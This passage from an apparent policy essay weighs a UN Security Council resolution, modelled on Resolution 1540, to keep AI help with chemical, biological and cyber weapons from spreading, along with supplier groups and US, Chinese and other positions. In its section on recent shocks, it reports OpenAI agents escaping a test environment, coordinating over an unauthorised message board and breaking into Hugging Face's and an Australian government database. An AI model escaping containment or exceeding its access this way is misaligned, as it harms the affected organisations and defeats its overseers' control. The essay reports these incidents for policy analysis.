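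Toner accepts that adaptation may fail if AI advances very quickly and several new threats arrive at once. She also favours limited efforts to delay the spread of a dangerous capability, because every extra month helps the defenders, but she opposes trying to prevent access indefinitely. When she questions people who call for non-proliferation, she often finds that they want a delay of a year or two and time to prepare, which is close to her position.

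Delay and preparation depend on each other, but Resolution 1540 is a model only for delay. It contains no duty to prepare for an attack, and an AI resolution should add one. Two clauses would be especially worthwhile. A state whose developers or testers find a listed capability in a closed model should have to warn other governments confidentially, so that they know roughly how much time they have to prepare. States should also require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers.

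The second clause would build on what the existing controls do best, which is to restrict physical goods. AI can supply advice, but not a microbial culture, a fermenter or a piece of DNA. As advice becomes easier to get, preventing an attack depends more on controlling these goods, and the controls can be applied without knowing which model an attacker has used.

### Chemical and biological weapons only, or cyberattacks too?

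A narrow resolution would cover AI that helps with chemical and biological weapons. It could rely on the definitions in the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention, and on the Australia Group's lists. The controls would inconvenience fairly few people, because most users never need detailed help with a listed pathogen, and an AI company can identify many of the others through their laboratories.

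The case for including cyberattacks is that AI's hacking abilities are easier to demonstrate. Models can find and exploit flaws in real software during tests, whereas novices with AI got much weaker results in the 2025 laboratory trial. Hackers also don't need specialised equipment such as fermenters, so controls on goods wouldn't stop them if controls on AI failed. The first large attack might well be a cyberattack, which a resolution that left out hacking would not cover.

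However, defenders need the same skill as attackers. A bank looks for flaws in its own software to repair them, and the model it uses could also find flaws in someone else's. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help more organisations inspect their systems, including old ones that get little attention. This argument serves the company's interests, but it is reasonable. There is no equally good reason for the general public to be able to produce a listed toxin. Governments would also have to agree on which cyberattacks count as mass harm, without a treaty to start from.

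A narrow mandate seems better for a binding resolution. The Council should impose duties on every state only where it can clearly describe the forbidden result, as it can for chemical and biological weapons. It could ask states to report what they are doing about AI and cyberattacks without imposing duties yet.

### An Australia Group for AI suppliers

Governments could also start coordinating AI controls without the Security Council. AI policy now resembles chemical export controls in 1984, when each country had its own rules and buyers exploited the differences. The American order of June 2026 restricted foreigners' access to two hosted models, while China's draft does not cover such access. Customers who cannot get a model in one country therefore have good reason to try the other.

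A group of countries that supply AI could agree on common tests and a common list of dangerous capabilities, which each member would apply through its own law. Members could share information about suspicious customers, as the Australia Group does. They could also adapt the group's no-undercut policy. If one government held back a model because it gave too much help with a listed pathogen, another would consult it before allowing the release of a model with similar test results. The second government could still allow the release, but developers would find it harder to argue that a rival abroad is about to publish the same thing.

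Such a group could act faster than the Council because it could change its tests without a new resolution. It would also need fewer members than the Australia Group, since only a few countries have leading AI developers.

One of those countries is China, and this is the main difficulty. The Australia Group reaches consensus without Russia or China, but a suppliers' group for AI would need China. The Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek publish some of the strongest open-weight models, so a group without China would mostly restrain companies that already keep their weights secret. If China joined, the group would need agreement between the Chinese and US governments, which use export controls against each other. China's draft rules are partly a response to its rivalry with the United States.

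A suppliers' group would also leave out countries that have no leading developer but do have data centres, DNA companies or people willing to carry out an attack. Only a universal rule can oblige those countries to pass criminal laws and check who rents their computers. Countries outside the group would resent having rich suppliers decide who may use such an important technology, much as they resent the Australia Group.

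The two forms would work best together, with the Council setting a few basic duties and the suppliers maintaining the tests and the list. Resolution 1540 and the Australia Group already divide the work roughly this way, but a new resolution should avoid their worst ambiguity by stating, in its definition of a listed capability, whether the suppliers' list binds countries outside the group. If it does, those countries should have a vote on what goes on it; otherwise, the Council should publish a short list of its own. Neither version is possible until somebody has tests that several governments trust, so the suppliers would have to go first.

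## Would states adopt and carry out such a resolution?

The Security Council can adopt a resolution only if at least nine of its 15 members vote for it and no permanent member vetoes it. Resolution 1540 won all 15 votes in 2004 under unusually good conditions. The shock of the September 2001 attacks was still recent, and the five permanent members had already agreed on a draft. The resolution left these members' own weapons programmes almost untouched and targeted terrorists and traffickers, whom none of them defended.

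Sponsors of an AI resolution could not count on the same conditions in late 2026. The Council has been discussing AI for more than three years, and governments still disagree about whether the Council should have any role in governing it.

### Three years of meetings

Britain convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The US government then favoured international rules. Secretary of State Antony Blinken told the second meeting that "rules of the road" could minimise AI's risks, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. At the same meeting Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said that current AI posed no significantly greater threat than search engines and textbooks, and asked governments not to hinder open-source models.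 By summer 2025, developers' own tests in biology had weakened his comparison with search engines.

South Korea held an open debate on 24 September 2025, at which it and Britain called for formal controls on military AI. Donald Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said there that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*).

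On 31 December 2025 Slovenia, whose two-year term was ending, issued a statement on AI and international security with France, Denmark and Greece. The four said they would continue to follow AI's implications for the Council's work, but took no position on how to govern AI. The Stimson Center thinks this vagueness was useful because it let interested members keep discussing AI without fighting over jurisdiction. It also shows how little the four could agree on, and only France was a permanent member.

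Even a non-binding text on a familiar subject can be hard to agree on. In September 2026 the Council was due to adopt its first presidential statement on terrorism in five years. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports that the talks beforehand were tense, partly because of new language on technology.

On 23 September, France's foreign minister chaired the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued that AI makes dual-use expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, which would bring AI within the Council's responsibilities. A future sponsor could use the same argument to ask the Council to declare a threat to the peace, as it did in Resolution 1540.

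People who build AI also spoke at the meeting. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted states to be able to test leading models and verify one another's commitments. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models, wanted more open-source AI and compulsory disclosure of what AI agents had done in security incidents. Each proposal suits the speaker's business, since Anthropic keeps its weights secret and Hugging Face depends on published weights.

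*Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the organisers had also invited DeepSeek and Moonshot. But *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), Xinhua's Chinese report on the meeting, names four invited speakers, and neither company is among them. Both companies would have a lot to lose from a limit on publishing model weights, and a workable limit will be hard to write without them.

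### What governments want

#### The United States and China

The day before the French meeting, Trump told the General Assembly that international oversight of AI was a "globalist scheme". Kratsios was milder in the Council, where he warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". His warning still allowed for dialogue, and within days the United States had agreed to one with China. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that, after a summit in Washington, the two governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and talks in November on risks and benefits. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government called them the "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

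Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but had not gone into a definition. Five days later, in the Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri was still urging the two governments to discuss what developers must do before releasing a system, which an AI resolution would have to specify.

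China is friendlier to the UN. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. But China also wants open models to spread. The chair of a July 2026 conference in Shanghai called open source a vital path to inclusive AI development and asked governments to respect companies' own choices about it. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) also records the signing of an agreement to create a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. The organization's main aim is to help developing countries build and use AI, and it will be open to every country.

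The Shanghai statement calls for joint action against the malicious use of AI by terrorists, extremists and transnational criminal groups, with crisis management arrangements "on a global scale". That passage would fit easily into a resolution like 1540. China could probably vote for a duty to outlaw such misuse, but persuading it to accept a duty to withhold open weights would be much harder.

#### Russia and Europe

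Russia's deputy ambassador told the September meeting that people must keep control of AI, but that each state should decide its own controls. He wanted any dialogue to be intergovernmental, inclusive and based on consensus. These positions would allow Russia to oppose both binding rules and a role for companies or independent experts in writing them.

France asked countries to make common rules within the UN and build a global system of AI governance. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, spoke more about what governments should do at home, such as making AI companies more transparent and preparing for accidents. Before the General Assembly opened, leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures for advanced AI. The United States and China declined to support them. The EU already has binding rules for general-purpose models sold in Europe, so a similar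 international duty would be less of a burden for its members than for other countries.

#### Developing countries

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's general debate in 2026. Four years earlier, only five delegations had mentioned it. Many governments want a say in the rules but do not necessarily want restrictions. The Stimson Center found that developing countries at the 2025 debate repeatedly said they feared being left behind. If rich countries write the standards and a few companies keep the best models, poorer countries could have to pay for access on terms they had no part in setting.

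This fear has a practical basis, because a university that can't afford a hosted model can still download an open one. States that share it also have some voting power in the Council, where seven of the 15 seats go to elected members from Africa, Asia and Latin America. If all seven refused to vote for a resolution, it would get at most eight votes and fail, even with all five permanent members in favour. Sponsors would therefore need to offer more than the assistance clause in Resolution 1540, which nobody has a duty to act on. Guaranteed access to models for hospitals and help with defences against hacking would be a better offer.

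### Testing the conditions of 2004

#### A recent shock

AI has produced alarming incidents, but none comparable to the attacks of September 2001. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, cites a count of about 17,600 actions over five days. On the day of the French meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

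These incidents made the danger easier to picture, as the Khan affair did in 2004, but they support a different kind of rule. Resolution 1540 deals with people who want weapons, while the summer's intruder was a leading company's own software acting against instructions. An order to keep dangerous models away from terrorists would not have prevented either incident. A resolution responding to these incidents would mainly concern testing and containment inside companies, the kind of oversight the US government resists most.

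#### Agreement among the permanent members

The United States asked in 2003 for the resolution that became 1540, but in 2026 it is the permanent member most openly opposed to global rules on AI. Even Xi's position contrasts with Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026).

A resolution can pass when permanent members abstain, so a sponsor would not need all five to vote for it. But an American abstention would help much less here than on most subjects, because governments would be unlikely to set up an expensive system of controls if the country with the largest AI companies had refused to endorse it.

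#### A target that nobody defends

Whether states would adopt and carry out such a resolution depends on how narrowly its sponsors define the target. Amodei's proposed ban has a good chance of wide support because no government defends a private group that uses AI to make a biological weapon. But Resolution 1540 already requires states to outlaw this conduct, so a new resolution that went no further would add little except emphasis.

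Every restriction that would make a new resolution more useful would face opposition from at least one state. China defends open-weight models, and the United States defends its companies' freedom to develop closed ones. Several permanent members would want to keep hacking tools for their own intelligence agencies.

#### Little cost at home

The burden on states varies in much the same way. Criminal penalties for misuse would place almost no burden on the leading countries. A duty to protect secret weights would add little, because companies already have a commercial reason to do so. Compulsory testing with a power to delay release would be a heavy burden, because a competitor abroad could use the delay to catch up. Trump told the General Assembly that he would not "stifle growth" of something he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution. The nuclear powers did not face this problem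 in 2004, since nobody was asking them to slow down their own programmes.

A resolution against private misuse looks possible within a few years. One that binds developers before release would do far more good, but it looks very unlikely unless American policy changes.

### What the General Assembly has built

The General Assembly has made more progress on AI than the Security Council, though with weaker tools. In August 2025 it established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members assess evidence on the technology's opportunities, risks and effects. It also established the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a series of meetings at which every UN member can speak, with follow-up sessions planned for 2026 and 2027.

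The panel is already producing useful work. The panel published an account in September 2026, as the Assembly opened, of how OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board before the Hugging Face break-in. Foreign ministries without AI specialists can now get such information from a source that is neither a developer nor a rival government.

Neither body can require anyone to act, so the panel cannot make a company hand over a model for testing and the dialogue cannot make a government change its law. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a Council debate on 24 November 2026 that governments must use the two bodies to build cooperation. He wanted them to agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods for evaluating and verifying risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also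 called for work towards a multilateral framework with independent oversight.

States are still a long way from adopting and carrying out such a resolution. Bruun and colleagues found that many international talks on AI and security in 2025 were exploratory, with governments agreeing on terms and identifying concerns. But a binding resolution would need trusted tests more than anything else, and the panel is a sensible place to compare testing methods. The Shanghai statement endorsed both bodies, so China would have trouble dismissing the panel's findings as Western.

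### Which states matter?

Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) calls the United States and China the two dominant players in AI development. If both countries required their developers to test models, protect model weights and check customers, their laws would cover most of the companies that matter for the next year or two. American law also applies to Hugging Face, an important distributor of other countries' open models.

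The United States and China can pass such laws without the Council's permission, and either can veto a resolution that would require it to do so. For the most important duties, a resolution would therefore mostly record an agreement the two had already made. It would contribute more in countries where people might go to avoid American and Chinese rules.

| Way around the rules | What American and Chinese law could do | What a universal duty would add |
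|---|---|---|
| **A developer moves to a country without rules** | Restrict the chips and weights it takes along | The new host would have to regulate it |
| **A customer resells access to a hosted model** | Make the company check customers and close suspect accounts | Police where the reseller lives could prosecute |
| **Someone runs a downloaded model on rented machines** | Regulate cloud companies at home | Cloud companies elsewhere would have to check customers |
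| **An attacker works where the conduct is no crime** | Little, unless the attacker travels | An offence, and a firmer basis for sharing evidence |

Relocation is a modest risk at present because a leading developer needs huge data centres, advanced chips and hundreds of specialists, and can't move them quietly. The risk will grow as the computing needed for a given ability falls and more countries can host a capable developer.

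Resale is a more immediate problem, because a reseller needs only a company name, a bank account and customers. Van Anraat similarly traded with Iraq through companies in several countries. A developer can close a reseller's account, but the reseller can open another under a new name. Only the government of the country where the reseller operates can easily search its office and bring charges.

Some of what a universal duty would require already exists on paper, in Resolution 1540 and in a UN convention on cybercrime that opened for signature in 2025. The new duties would require resellers and cloud companies to know their customers.

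Many states would be slow to carry out these duties, as they have been with Resolution 1540's trade controls. A state that takes ten years to pass a law will not stop a particular model from spreading, but its checks on data centres and DNA companies would still be useful once they began. A new committee could concentrate on the few dozen states that have such businesses, if its members let it set priorities and avoided the deadlocks of the 1540 Committee.

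### Could a crisis change the politics?

The Council adopted Resolution 1373 only 17 days after the attacks of September 2001. If investigators found that a small group had used an open-weight model to prepare an attack that killed thousands of people, objections that now look immovable might disappear just as quickly.

American hostility to global governance would not necessarily prevent such a resolution. The Bush administration rejected a verification protocol for biological weapons but backed Resolutions 1373 and 1540, which imposed obligations on other governments without subjecting the United States to inspections. Another administration that dislikes international oversight could find the same arrangement attractive after an attack, especially if it blamed lax controls abroad.

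American policy on AI has also been changeable, as the June 2026 order against Anthropic showed. A president who changed course would have support from the parts of the industry that are already asking for limits. On 12 September Amodei called on AI companies to slow the pace of improvement and give independent evaluators complete access. Altman and Elon Musk publicly supported him, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the fears overblown.

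But a crisis could also divide the Council. If the attackers had used a Chinese model, China might see American demands for controls as an attempt to hurt Chinese companies, and the United States might react similarly if the model were American. Investigators could need months to establish which model the group had used, because someone who runs a downloaded model privately leaves no record with its developer. Covid-19 divided the Council, which did not adopt a resolution on the pandemic until 1 July 2020, partly because the United States and China could not agree on whether to mention the World Health Organization.

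If states agreed on a text within days, it would probably be poor. Diplomats would tend to write rules for the attack that had just happened, using whichever test or computing limit was available. They would have little time to ask hospitals, universities and small developers how the rules would affect them. Some governments might also suspect, as Pakistan did in 2004, that a powerful state wanted a legal excuse for using force, perhaps against a data centre.

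Governments can reduce these risks by preparing a draft before they need it, with definitions that technical experts have tested on real models. They should also give any emergency resolution an expiry date of two or three years, so that its supporters would need a new vote to keep it.
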